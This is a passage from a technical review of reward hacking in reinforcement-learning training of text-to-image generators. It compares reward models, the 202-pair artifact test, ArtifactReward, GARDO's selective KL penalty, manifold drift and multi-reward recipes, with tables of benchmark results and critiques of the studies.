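| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS and detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

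The opposite failures are clear only in the larger generator. HPS made its pictures more attractive but less realistic and less faithful to the prompt. The detector made them slightly more faithful but less realistic and marginally less attractive. With the small generator, every reward improved all three grades, probably because the generator started out so poor that almost any sensible training helped. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking requires the policy to end up worse than it began, so these grades count against HPS on the larger generator but not on the smaller one. Hong and colleagues don't say which checkpoints they graded, and an HPS checkpoint from after the collapse would presumably have done much worse.

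WISE is also a poor test of object positions, such as whether a cup is above a racket. *Pref-GRPO* has better evidence from a different generator, FLUX.1-dev. Training it on HPSv2 with Flow-GRPO lowered its T2I-CompBench scores from 28.0 to 22.1 for 2D positions, from 40.0 to 33.8 for 3D positions, and from 61.9 to 56.3 for counting. Its scores for colour, shape and texture rose, as did its PickScore and ImageReward scores. The training therefore mainly damaged the number and arrangement of objects, which fits Su and colleagues' finding that HPSv2 does no better than chance on positions.

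This damage doesn't always occur. When Jiang and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-7B on HPS alone, its score for positions rose from 0.206 to 0.238, though training on the detector alone raised it to 0.304. Their standard run was shorter, at 1,600 steps, and their generator first wrote a description of the scene, which may have helped it keep track of the objects.

### Two rewards together

Training with both HPS and the detector was steadier than training with either alone, and the gains were more moderate. But Hong and colleagues found that training still favoured HPS, and the pictures remained saturated and unrealistic. They conclude that combining rewards only partly solves the problem. The WISE grades are more favourable to the combination, which beat the untrained generator on every measure at both sizes.

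The way the two scores are combined could explain why the saturation persisted. Jiang and colleagues average the raw rewards, and Hong and colleagues may have done the same. HPS scores for two pictures of the same prompt often differ by less than 0.05, while a wrong position lowers the detector's score by 0.6, so the detector's scores determine the ranking whenever they differ. Once every picture in a group passes the detector's checks, only the HPS scores differ, and GRPO scales up those small differences. As the generator gets better at including the requested objects, a larger share of the training would therefore depend on HPS alone.

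Some human evidence favours combined rewards. Jiang and colleagues had eight graduate students rank pictures from four trained generators by appearance alone, with 3 points for first place and 0 for last. The generator trained on HPS and the detector averaged 1.94, and adding a model that answers questions about each object raised this to 2.06. The generator trained on the question-answering model alone averaged only 0.22. The fourth generator, also trained on a single reward, averaged 1.78, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that reward was the detector or ORM. But when ORM was added as a fourth reward, the position score fell from 0.338 to 0.280 and the colour score from 0.813 to 0.760.

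### Malformed objects in every run

Hong and colleagues found three kinds of damage under all four rewards, and they call this a shared blind spot. The images had distorted shapes, such as an impossible tennis racket; duplicated or broken parts, such as an extra head; and merged objects, such as a human body with a bear's head.

As with GenEval, the detector's rules don't penalise a second racket unless the prompt gives a number. They also don't penalise a distorted racket that the detector still recognises.

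Hong and colleagues go further and say that reinforcement learning produces the damage by exploiting a loophole in the rewards. Their measurements support a weaker claim, that training failed to repair the pictures. During training they tracked a score that rises as visible damage falls, and they report that no existing reward raised it meaningfully. On EvalAlign, a benchmark in which a vision-language model grades how faithful pictures are to reality, Janus-Pro-1B scored 0.764 before reinforcement learning, and the four trained versions scored between 0.756 and 0.784. The model apparently drew malformed objects before this training and continued to draw them afterward. Some rewards may have encouraged particular kinds of damage, but showing this would require counting damaged pictures before and after training.

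### 202 pairs of clean and damaged pictures

To test whether the rewards can detect this damage, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair have the same prompt, but people judged one to be clean and the other visibly damaged. A reward gets 1 point for scoring the clean picture higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for scoring the damaged one higher. The last column, calculated from their counts, leaves out the ties.

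| Reward | Right | Tie | Wrong | Accuracy | Right when not tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 | 53% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 | 78% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 | 74% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 | 78% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 | 81% |

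HPS and Grounding DINO have similar accuracy, 0.53 and 0.58, because a tie counts as half a correct answer. The detector ties on 143 of the 202 pairs, which gives it 71.5 of its 117.5 points. On the other 59 pairs it is right 46 times, or 78%, far better than chance. Presumably some objects in these pairs are so badly deformed that the detector misses them. HPS never ties, and its 108 correct answers out of 202 are about what chance would produce.

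In one pair, generated for the prompt "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair", HPS scores the clean picture 0.3293 and the damaged one 0.3362. If these two pictures were a whole GRPO group, the HPS advantages would be −1 for the clean picture and +1 for the damaged one, even though the scores differ by only 0.0069. The detector scores both pictures 0.4, so both advantages would be zero and the group would provide no training signal.

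A tie can be harmful, however. Suppose a group of four pictures for "a photo of a bird above a scissors" has two with the objects in the right places, one clean and one damaged, and two with the bird underneath. Under Jiang and colleagues' rules, the scores are 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.4, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The damaged picture is reinforced as strongly as the clean one. Training with the detector therefore reinforces any damage that accompanies a correct arrangement, even though the detector doesn't favour damage.

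HPS gives the same picture the same score every time, so its errors depend on features of the picture rather than on chance. If vivid colour raises the score regardless of damage, HPS's choices will look random on pairs where colour and damage are unrelated, but training will still move the generator steadily towards vivid colour. This bias accumulates over thousands of updates, whereas random errors would mostly cancel out.

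*Pref-GRPO* points out that shrinking or clipping the advantages makes the updates smaller but doesn't correct their direction. It instead has a vision-language model compare the pictures in a group two at a time, and uses each picture's share of wins as the reward. On FLUX.1-dev this gave better results than HPSv2 on every reported measure, including counting and position. But the method also changes the judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using wins. A judge that can't detect damage would still have to pick a winner from each pair, and its guesses would become rewards spread across the full range from 0 to 1.

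Results on the 202 pairs also show that HPS is an imperfect stand-in for preference rewards in general. ImageReward scores 0.68, the best result among the existing rewards, perhaps because its annotators saw so many malformed bodies. Hong and colleagues didn't train a generator on ImageReward or test HPSv3 on the pairs. The aesthetic predictor does significantly worse than chance, so training on it alone might favour damaged pictures.

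All these figures depend on how the pairs were chosen. If some of the damaged pictures came from a generator trained on HPS, that training had already favored high HPS scores, so HPS would do worse on them than on ordinary damaged pictures. The paper says the pictures are model-generated but doesn't say which version of the generator made them.

### A question about damage

ArtifactReward, the most accurate reward in the table, is Hong and colleagues' remedy. It is an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with its weights unchanged and a carefully worded question. The model looks at a picture and answers whether it contains unrealistic artefacts, and the reward is the relative probability of "no":

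```
ArtifactReward = p(no) / ( p(yes) + p(no) )
```

Finding the wording took about 200 labelled pictures, some clean and some damaged. According to Hong and colleagues' supplement, the search began with a short question about whether anything in the picture looks unrealistic, then repeated these steps:

1. Run each candidate question on the labelled pictures and collect the ones it gets wrong.
2. Have a language model reflect on samples of these errors and rewrite the question.
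3. Score the old and new questions by how much probability they lead the vision-language model to give to the correct labels.
4. Keep the best few and start again.

The final question has the model check for odd lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, but ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal content, such as a melting clock in a surrealist picture.

The accuracy of 0.80 is promising, but Hong and colleagues don't say whether the 200 or so pictures used to tune the question are separate from the 202 test pairs. Any overlap would inflate the result, though a few sentences can't store pictures the way trained weights can. Hong and colleagues also don't report the accuracy of the original question, so we can't tell how much of the result comes from the search and how much from asking a capable model about damage.

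ArtifactReward works only as an addition to other rewards, because its question doesn't mention the prompt. A flawless picture of an empty wall could get full marks for "a photo of a cow". The next table shows how adding ArtifactReward changed the WISE grades of Janus-Pro-1B.

| Other rewards | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | +0.004 | +0.125 | −0.065 |
| Detector | +0.025 | +0.145 | +0.067 |
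| ORM | +0.013 | +0.085 | +0.004 |
| HPS and detector | +0.015 | +0.096 | −0.075 |
| The *T2I-R1* mixture | +0.007 | +0.064 | −0.048 |

Realism improved in every setting. The aesthetic grade fell in the three settings that include HPS, which Hong and colleagues expected because ArtifactReward discourages exaggerated colour. The generator trained on HPS and ArtifactReward still scored 0.547 for aesthetics, compared with 0.379 for the untrained generator. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism from 0.452 to 0.576, while adding the detector raised it only to 0.481, so the gain doesn't come merely from a second reward weakening the influence of HPS.

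The larger generator's realism also improved in every setting, but its other scores did not always. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS and the detector barely changed consistency on WISE. It slightly lowered the visual quality grade, from 0.462 to 0.456, on a second benchmark that uses two fine-tuned models as judges.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models judging pictures. GPT-4o grades the images for WISE, and it could miss the same faults as ArtifactReward, even though ArtifactReward is built on a different model. A generator trained on ArtifactReward might learn to produce damage that both miss, or to avoid complicated scenes where damage is likely. Hong and colleagues had people label the clean and damaged pairs, but they report no human comparison of generators trained with and without ArtifactReward. That is the most important comparison missing from the study, and it would be fairly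 cheap to run.

The other main limit is that both generators tested are sizes of Janus-Pro, which draws small pictures patch by patch. *Pref-GRPO*'s results on FLUX.1-dev suggest that the HPS failures also occur in flow models, but there is no matching test of the detector's failures or of ArtifactReward. A stronger generator would probably draw fewer mangled rackets, and its remaining faults could be harder for a seven-billion-parameter model to detect. Combined rewards may also work differently on current generators, such as those in Arena's recipe, discussed later.

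## GARDO: penalising only the scores that look untrustworthy

In Hong and colleagues' experiment, adding a detector to HPS only partly reduced the oversaturation, and training then had to balance two scores. GARDO, which He and colleagues released in December 2025, keeps a single reward. It uses two other scorers only to identify images whose reward looks suspiciously high, and it restrains training on those images. GARDO was meant to fix a drawback of Flow-GRPO, whose KL penalty protects image quality but limits learning from every image, including those with reliable rewards.

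### What the penalty protects and what it costs

Training on a rule-based reward can greatly improve a generator. When Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with the penalty, its score for positions rose from 0.24 to 0.99, and for counting from 0.50 to 0.95. Some of the improvement carried over to new requests. A version trained on 60 kinds of object scored 0.90 on 20 other kinds, up from 0.64. After training on two to four objects, the generator drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%.

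On the text task, too, the penalty barely lowered the final reward, which averaged 0.92 with it and 0.93 without. The DeQA quality score stayed at about 4.06 with the penalty and fell from 4.07 to 3.66 without it. Liu and colleagues say the penalty isn't equivalent to stopping early, because the penalised run takes longer but eventually reaches the same reward and keeps its image quality.

He et al. repeated these experiments with a fixed number of training steps. They then generated images from the 200 varied prompts in DrawBench and scored them with measures that had not been used as rewards in training. Without a penalty, 600 steps on the OCR reward raised text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.93, while HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 8.11. The GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52, so the generator also got worse at drawing the right objects.

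Training on GenEval did more damage. After 2,000 steps without a penalty, the GenEval score had risen from 0.63 to 0.95, but HPSv3 had fallen to 6.73, about 3 points below the untrained generator's score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size means people would prefer the untrained generator's images roughly 95% of the time. Diversity, measured as the average distance between a vision network's representations of images for the same prompt, fell from 21.84 to 15.6. The example images have noise, blurred backgrounds and ripples around edges.

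With a penalty of β = 0.01, the GenEval score reached only 0.81 in the same 2,000 steps, but HPSv3 rose to 10.17, above the untrained generator's score. On the text task, the penalised run scored 0.86, with an HPSv3 of 9.89. Both penalised runs also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Without the penalty, that change hardly helped HPSv3, which was still only 6.91 after GenEval training, so the penalty must account for most of the difference.

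The 0.81 is due more to slow learning than to a ceiling, since Liu and colleagues reached 0.95 with a penalty and more time. Speed still matters in practice, because He and colleagues report about 49 seconds per step on eight GPUs, which means 2,000 steps take more than a day.

### Why a small error in the reward matters

The argument for GARDO starts from the best possible policy under the penalised objective, which the first section gave without a derivation. The derivation takes one line of algebra:

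```
E(r) − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)  =  β · log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p_best)

where  p_best(x) = p_ref(x) · exp( r(x) / β ) / Z
```

Z doesn't depend on the policy p, so training can change only the last term. KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is p_best, where the divergence is zero.

Suppose two pictures of an "OPEN DAILY" sign are equally good and equally likely under the reference model. The text reader misreads one letter in the more natural picture, which scores 0.9, and reads the flat, bold one correctly, which scores 1.0. With β at 0.04, this spurious gain of 0.1 makes the bold picture about 12 times as likely as the other (exp(0.1/0.04) ≈ 12).

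With β at 0.01, the factor would be about 22,000, so the penalty would hardly restrain the policy. Yet the run with this setting kept its image quality, probably because the policy was still far from the optimum after 2,000 steps and the penalty slowed its movement. The formula also assumes raw rewards. When GRPO divides by a small standard deviation, it magnifies the reward gap and weakens the penalty further.

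He and colleagues conclude that only images with spurious rewards need the penalty. If the reward ranks two images in the same order as people would, making the better one more likely does no harm. This argument is reasonable for quality but not for variety. Even a perfectly accurate reward can make one style exponentially more likely than another that people like almost as much. Liu and colleagues' unpenalised PickScore run ended up with a single style, although its quality scores rose. This is partly why GARDO needs a separate diversity term.

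### How GARDO picks the images

The reward being optimised is the proxy. The two auxiliary scorers are ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, both cheap to run. For each prompt, training goes like this:

1. Generate 24 images and score them with the proxy.
2. Calculate each image's win rate under the proxy, which is the share of the batch that it beats.
3. Calculate its win rates under ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, and average the two.
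4. Subtract this average from the win rate under the proxy. A large excess means the image does much better on the proxy than on the other scorers.
5. Apply the KL penalty, with β at 0.04, only to the images with the largest excess, initially the top 10%.
6. Multiply each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group.
7. Update the generator. From time to time, replace the reference model with a copy of the current policy.

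Suppose an image of a sign beats 80% of the batch on the OCR reward, but only 15% on ImageReward and 5% on the aesthetic predictor. Its excess is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, so it probably gets the penalty. Another image beats 80% on the OCR reward, 70% on ImageReward and 60% on the aesthetic predictor. Its excess is 0.15, so training can move towards it without the penalty. Using ranks avoids directly comparing an OCR reward between 0 and 1 with an aesthetic score of around 5.

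The penalty pulls the network's predictions along a suspicious image's denoising path back towards the reference model's. It doesn't reduce the image's reward, so the image keeps its positive advantage and training still makes it more likely. GARDO is therefore gentler than a method that discards doubtful scores.

The top 10% is also a relative standard, since every batch has one, whether its images are all excellent or all damaged. He and colleagues let the percentage change during training. It grows by a tenth when the batch's average excess is higher than in any of the last 20 epochs, and shrinks by a tenth when the average is lower than in all of them.

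But if the code follows the published formulas, the percentage of images penalised responds to ties in the proxy's scores, not to growing disagreement between scorers. In a batch without ties, win rates average just under one half for every scorer, so the average excess is always zero. Ties in the proxy's scores lower its average win rate, because an image doesn't beat one with the same score. As more signs earn a perfect 1.0, ties become more common, the average excess falls and the rule penalises fewer images. The percentage stayed around 10% in the published curves, so this probably made little difference to the results.

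### Resetting the reference model

An image that the original generator almost never draws also has a low probability under p_best, because p_best includes p_ref as a factor. He et al. see this as a barrier to learning new things. They reset the reference model whenever the KL term exceeds a small threshold, or after 100 steps at most, so a 2,000-step run has at least about 20 resets.

Resets also remove the link to the original generator. If training reached the optimum before each reset, the policy after two rounds would be proportional to p_ref · exp(2r/β), the same as after one round with half the β. The spurious 0.1 would then make an image about 148 times as likely, instead of 12 times. Real training doesn't get that far between resets, but the effect is in the same direction. A penalty with a moving reference limits how quickly the policy changes, but not how far it eventually moves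 from the original generator.

In the longest OCR run, GARDO's text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96 between 600 and 1,400 steps, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51, the GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.60 and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03. These losses are small, and a much longer run would show whether they level off.

The diversity term in step 6 uses DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, to turn each image into a vector. An image unlike the others in its group keeps more of its advantage than one with a near-duplicate. Only positive advantages change, so a bad image gains nothing by being unusual. Distances between images for the same prompt are usually well below 1, so the rule as written shrinks every positive advantage and leaves the negative ones at full size, although He and colleagues describe it as amplifying diverse images.

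### Nearly equal scores

Dividing by the standard deviation gives trivial differences as much weight as large ones, so He and colleagues also tried leaving that step out. Suppose a group of four images scores 0.30, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.32. The mean is 0.31 and the standard deviation is about 0.007:

| Scores | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.31, 0.31, 0.32 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | −0.01, 0, 0, 0.01 |
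| 0.10, 0.50, 0.50, 0.90 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | −0.40, 0, 0, 0.40 |

*Pref-GRPO* shows that the size of the update is proportional to 1 divided by the standard deviation. This factor is about 141 for the first group and 3.5 for the second. Without the division, the first group has about one-fortieth as much influence as the second.

This change made little difference in He and colleagues' runs, raising HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32 after OCR training and from 6.73 to 6.91 after GenEval training. But OCR and GenEval rewards change in fairly large steps. One wrong letter in a ten-letter sign lowers the OCR reward by 0.1, so near-ties like 0.31 and 0.32 are rare. Learned rewards produce near-ties much more often, and He and colleagues don't report a separate test of the change with a learned reward.

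*Pref-GRPO* replaces the scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons. If the vision-language model that judges the pairs ranks all four images, their win rates are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, which GRPO turns into advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Any complete ranking of four images gives these same four values, and they are no smaller than the old advantages, so win rates can't reduce the influence of a trivial difference. They help only if the model orders similar images more accurately than a scorer that sees one image at a time.

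This seems to have been the case on FLUX.1-dev. *Pref-GRPO* uses its own benchmark, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro checks specific requirements in 600 prompts. The untrained generator scored 61.3. Training on UnifiedReward raised the score to 63.6, while training on win rates instead raised it to 69.5. He et al. object to the amount of computation, since comparing every pair in a group of 24 images takes 276 comparisons for each prompt.

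### Results

The table shows He and colleagues' main GenEval runs, all with 2,000 steps.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | CLIP | ImageReward | Aesthetic | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 0.83 | 5.07 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 0.73 | 4.80 | 15.6 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.5 | 28.7 | 0.97 | 5.15 | 21.73 |
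| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.1 | 28.6 | 0.90 | 5.01 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 0.95 | 5.09 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned as fast as the run without a penalty and avoided most of the damage. Its HPSv3 of 9.27 is still below the untrained generator's 9.70. At that gap, people would prefer the untrained generator's images about 61% of the time. On the text task, GARDO reached 0.92 in 600 steps with no visible loss in HPSv3 (9.75).

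The diversity term contributed 0.66 of the HPSv3 score in the GenEval run. The gate and the resets together contributed the rest, but He and colleagues don't test them separately. They also don't try applying the penalty to a random 10% of images, which would be the most direct test of whether it matters which images get the penalty, the central idea of the method. A penalty of 0.04 on a tenth of the images averages 0.004 per image, less than half the strength of the uniform penalty in the table, so some of GARDO's speed could come from a weaker average penalty.

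Liu and colleagues' slower run, which used an ordinary penalty, also compares well with GARDO. It reached 0.95, and its ImageReward score rose by 0.16, compared with 0.12 for GARDO. Its PickScore rose by 0.03, while GARDO's fell by 0.06. However, its aesthetic score fell by 0.14, while GARDO's rose by 0.02. The two groups' settings differ somewhat, but the final quality looks similar, so GARDO's advantage is mainly speed.

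The case for GARDO is stronger with DiffusionNFT, the reinforcement learning method that Su and colleagues also used. After 400 steps, DiffusionNFT scored 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3 with GARDO, compared with 0.72 and 11.51 with a uniform penalty. After 1,200 steps with the uniform penalty, GenEval had risen to 0.90 but HPSv3 had dropped to 10.04, so longer training didn't match GARDO here. However, GARDO's diversity term didn't prevent a substantial loss of variety. Diversity in its run was 14.57, a third below the untrained generator's 21.84.

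He et al. also tested whether GARDO helps a generator learn something it could barely do before. They trained the generator to draw one to nine objects and then asked it for ten or eleven.

| Training | 1 to 9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Penalty of 0.04 on every image | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Penalty of 0.01 on every image | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
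| No penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Accuracy on prompts for ten objects was 0.38 with GARDO and 0.28 without a penalty. He and colleagues call this an emerging behaviour, but training without the penalty also raised accuracy from 0.01 to 0.28, so most of the improvement came from the counting reward. GARDO's lead on eleven objects is only 0.03, and the table has no error bars.

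### Does disagreement show that a score is wrong?

GARDO measures uncertainty through disagreement, an idea from earlier reinforcement learning research in which several networks are trained to predict the same quantity from different samples of the data. Their predictions agree where data is plentiful and diverge where it is scarce, so disagreement is a fair sign that a prediction is unreliable.

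GARDO's scorers predict different quantities. A text reader checks spelling, while the aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt. A plain but correctly spelled sign will rank high on the first and low on the second, and both scores may be right. Scorers also often disagree on ordinary images. In Yu and Lu's measurements, PickScore and GenEval 2 ranked two images in the same order barely more often than chance.

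So a large excess means that an image has well-spelled text but looks worse than others in its batch, not that it lies outside the range where the text reader is reliable. This is still useful, because rule-based rewards often fail by giving a correct score to an image with other faults. The gate suits that failure better than the one He and colleagues' theory describes, in which the score itself is spurious.

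The auxiliary scorers can also share the proxy's mistakes, in which case the excess stays small. *Pref-GRPO*'s results suggest that this is a real risk for the two scorers in GARDO's gate, ImageReward and the aesthetic scorer. Training FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 made its images oversaturated and lowered its benchmark score from 61.3 to 58.8, but its ImageReward score rose from 1.27 to 1.34 and its aesthetic score from 6.13 to 6.20. Training on UnifiedReward made the images unnaturally dark, and the same two scores rose again. These scores are averages, so the gate might still catch some individual images.

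He et al. trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 with GARDO. They report that GARDO generalised better to other scores than Flow-GRPO did, and their examples show less unwanted detail. For the reason above, rising scores on other preference models are weak evidence that oversaturation went away.

Some shared errors would be even harder to catch. In Abdel Magid and colleagues' experiment, raising either the HPSv2 or the ImageReward score turned most Black subjects White, so if HPSv2 were the proxy, ImageReward would tend to reward the same change. In Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs, the aesthetic predictor did worse than chance at telling clean images from damaged ones, so it may sometimes clear a damaged image or flag a clean one.

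The evaluation also uses some of the same models as the method. GARDO lists ImageReward and the aesthetic score among its "unseen" metrics because training never maximises them, but both determine which images get the penalty, so training still depends on them. The diversity score uses DINOv3, which also supplies the distances in the diversity term.

Excluding the two scores used in the gate leaves PickScore, CLIP and HPSv3. The main result survives this stricter reading, since HPSv3 played no part in training and was 9.27 with GARDO, compared with 6.73 in the run without a penalty. The claim that GARDO preserves or improves on the original quality is less secure. After GenEval training with GARDO, CLIP and both gate scores were above the untrained generator's levels, but PickScore and HPSv3 were below them.

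HPSv3 is also a learned reward, and its training set didn't include images from a generator trained for 2,000 steps against an object detector. A 3-point fall alongside visible noise and blur is believable, but a 0.43-point difference between two generators with different styles could easily be scorer error. He and colleagues include no human evaluation. A human comparison of the untrained generator, the uniformly penalised one and GARDO on the DrawBench prompts could settle whether 9.27 is a real loss, and whether the 12.17 from DiffusionNFT is a real gain.

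### Damage from the update itself

GARDO's theory attributes the problem to errors in the reward, while *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, August 2026) attributes it to the way training moves the generator. Realistic images occupy a tiny part of the space of all pixel values, often pictured as a thin curved surface, or manifold. Pre-training trains the generator to produce images on that surface. A later update may move its images towards preferred regions but also off the surface.

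They prove that a small enough training step moves an image off the surface if the movement has any component perpendicular to the surface. The theorem applies to any loss, but it doesn't establish how often real updates have such a component, or how far off the surface an image must be before people notice.

Their experiments use direct preference optimisation, which trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected images without generating new ones. The version for flow models, FlowDPO, reduces the generator's prediction error on the preferred image and increases it on the rejected one. The generator can increase its error on the rejected image in countless ways, many of which don't lead to a realistic image.

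In a toy problem, the "images" are points on a curved surface in three dimensions, with two preferred bumps and a dip to avoid. With its weakest restraint, FlowDPO put 92% of its points in the preferred regions as seen from above, but none of them were on the surface. Training only on the preferred examples put 93.6% in those regions and kept 88.3% of all points on the surface. The preference labels were all correct, so mislabelled examples can't explain why FlowDPO's points missed the surface.

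He and colleagues could reply that this is still a problem of range. The pairs contain no points off the surface, so the data can't show that those points are bad. On that view, FlowDPO follows an implied reward into a region where the reward has no support. The two explanations overlap, but they imply different remedies. If the update causes the damage, we have no reason to expect damage only in the 10% of images on which scorers disagree.

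Han and colleagues therefore keep the generator tied to the preferred images. Their loss, ThermoDPO-weighted, is:

```
loss = τ · log( 1 + exp( (Δ_w − Δ_l) / τ ) + exp( (1 − t)² · ℓ_w / τ ) )
```

Here ℓ_w is the prediction error on the preferred image. Δ_w and Δ_l are the changes in error on the preferred and rejected images since training began, and τ sets the balance between the terms. Without the last exponential, this is FlowDPO. The added term penalises poor predictions of the preferred image, and it matters most near t = 0, when the image is almost finished.

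They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs chosen for correct text:

| Training | OCR | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 |
| FlowDPO with a KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 |
| ThermoDPO-weighted | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 |
| Preferred images only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 |

An ordinary KL penalty undid most of the damage from FlowDPO and gave the highest text accuracy. ThermoDPO-weighted had somewhat lower text accuracy but a higher HPSv3 score. In a comparison on 30 prompts, people generally preferred its visual quality over the alternatives, which is a useful but small check on HPSv3.

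Han and colleagues also distinguish rewards that score only one feature, such as OCR, from rewards that score the whole image, such as PickScore. Drift is easy to see with OCR because the reward doesn't penalise an ugly background. With PickScore, images can drift while still looking good, so the change may go unnoticed. This would fit Liu and colleagues' PickScore run, in which quality scores were high but the images lost variety.

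The two papers differ on whether a generator should leave its original range. GARDO, by He and colleagues, is meant to help it discover behaviours missing from the reference model. Han and colleagues point out that p_best is zero wherever p_ref is zero, so the theory behind preference training gives no reason to produce images outside the original range, though they accept that doing so can help a weak generator. The counting result doesn't settle the disagreement, because the untrained generator already drew ten objects about 1% of the time and GARDO made this more common. Han and colleagues haven't tested their explanation in online training such as GRPO, where the generator learns from images it has just made.

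### Ceilings and weak scorers

Ba, Zhang and colleagues, whose group also introduced the ICT score, offer a different explanation in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (May 2026). They argue that the highest score an image can reach without exploiting the scorer depends on the prompt, and may be far lower for one prompt than for another. A method that pushes every prompt towards the same high target will keep pushing after an image has reached this limit, and the score can then rise only by exploiting the scorer.

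They write the usual loss as a constant target minus the weighted rewards. This target has no effect on training, because a constant doesn't affect the gradient. The problem they describe would come from maximising the reward without a stopping point, whatever the target. Their account also applies less directly to GARDO's experiments, because GRPO compares each image only with others for the same prompt and so has no common target. Scores within a group that has reached its ceiling can still differ slightly, and GRPO can amplify those differences.

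The second cause they give is weak scorers. In their test, CLIP predicted human preferences correctly 60.3% of the time and HPS 72.9%, while their own ICT and HP models reached 87.6% and 88.5%. Some of the test data comes from the dataset they built to train ICT and HP, so the gap probably overstates how much better those models are.

One of their experiments illustrates the danger of checking a generator with a scorer similar to the one it was trained on. They trained a generator on CLIP alone for 400 steps. Its CLIP score rose by 7.3% and its ICT score by 6.2%, while HPS fell by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. ICT is a version of CLIP trained on labels that CLIP helped to produce. The images may have matched their prompts better, in which case both increases were deserved. But the fall in HP was a warning that anyone checking the generator only with ICT would have missed.

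Ba and colleagues' remedy gives each prompt a target the generator can already reach. Before training, they generate 50 images per prompt and score them on several rewards. The prompt's Pareto frontier consists of the images that no other image matches or beats on every reward. Training then moves the scores of weaker images towards the frontier using optimal transport, a method for matching one set of points to another with the least total distance. GPT-4o checks sample images at intervals. If it detects early signs of collapse, the program drops the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. Training with the remaining scorers can then extend the frontier.

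They also propose a stricter way to read learned scores. Because an average can rise while many individual images get worse, they measure the share of images that beat the untrained generator's on every reward. With their method, 48.0% of images did so on both ICT and HP, compared with 36.2% for training on HP alone. Their method's share fell to 17.1% when CLIP and HPS were also included. This measure shows one-sided gains that averages hide, but like GARDO's gate, it can't detect a fault that all the scorers miss.

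Unlike He and colleagues, they ran a sizeable human study, with ten annotators and 300 prompts. The annotators preferred the new method to the untrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo 76.3% of the time, and to the version trained on HP alone 61.3%. This is good evidence that the whole procedure improves this generator, but weaker evidence for the explanation, because the procedure changes the targets and removes bad scorers in the same run.

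## Arena's recipe: combining human votes with checklists

Developers who want a generator to draw attractive, accurate pictures with correct spelling usually score each picture on every quality and add the scores. *MammothModa2* (MammothModa Team, 2025), ByteDance's report on a model that both interprets and generates images, is typical. Its reward is a weighted combination of HPSv3, an aesthetic predictor, an OCR reward, UnifiedReward, GenEval, and a rating from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B of how well the picture matches the prompt. The report's reason for combining them is that any single score would bias the training. The trained model scored 0.87 on GenEval, but GenEval was also one of its rewards, and it still scored only 0.63 on counting.

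Adding scores doesn't remove a bias that the scorers share. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the sum of PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, weighted to balance their scales. A Gemini model preferred the results to the original model's pictures only 38.2% of the time, compared with 52.2% after training on PickScore alone. Training FLUX.1-dev on the sum gave 51.0%, about the same as no training. They attribute these results to a bias towards attractive pictures, which all four scorers share and the sum amplifies.

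Human votes support the first result. People preferred another trained version of the generator to the version trained on the sum 70.2% of the time, and to the untrained generator 55.9% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this implies that the version trained on the sum would beat the untrained generator about 35% of the time, close to Gemini's estimate.

That study came from UCLA and Arena, a company whose website lets people type a prompt, compare pictures from two unnamed generators and vote for the better one. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, October 2026), from the same two institutions, combined Arena's votes with written checklists to train two strong open-weight generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4.

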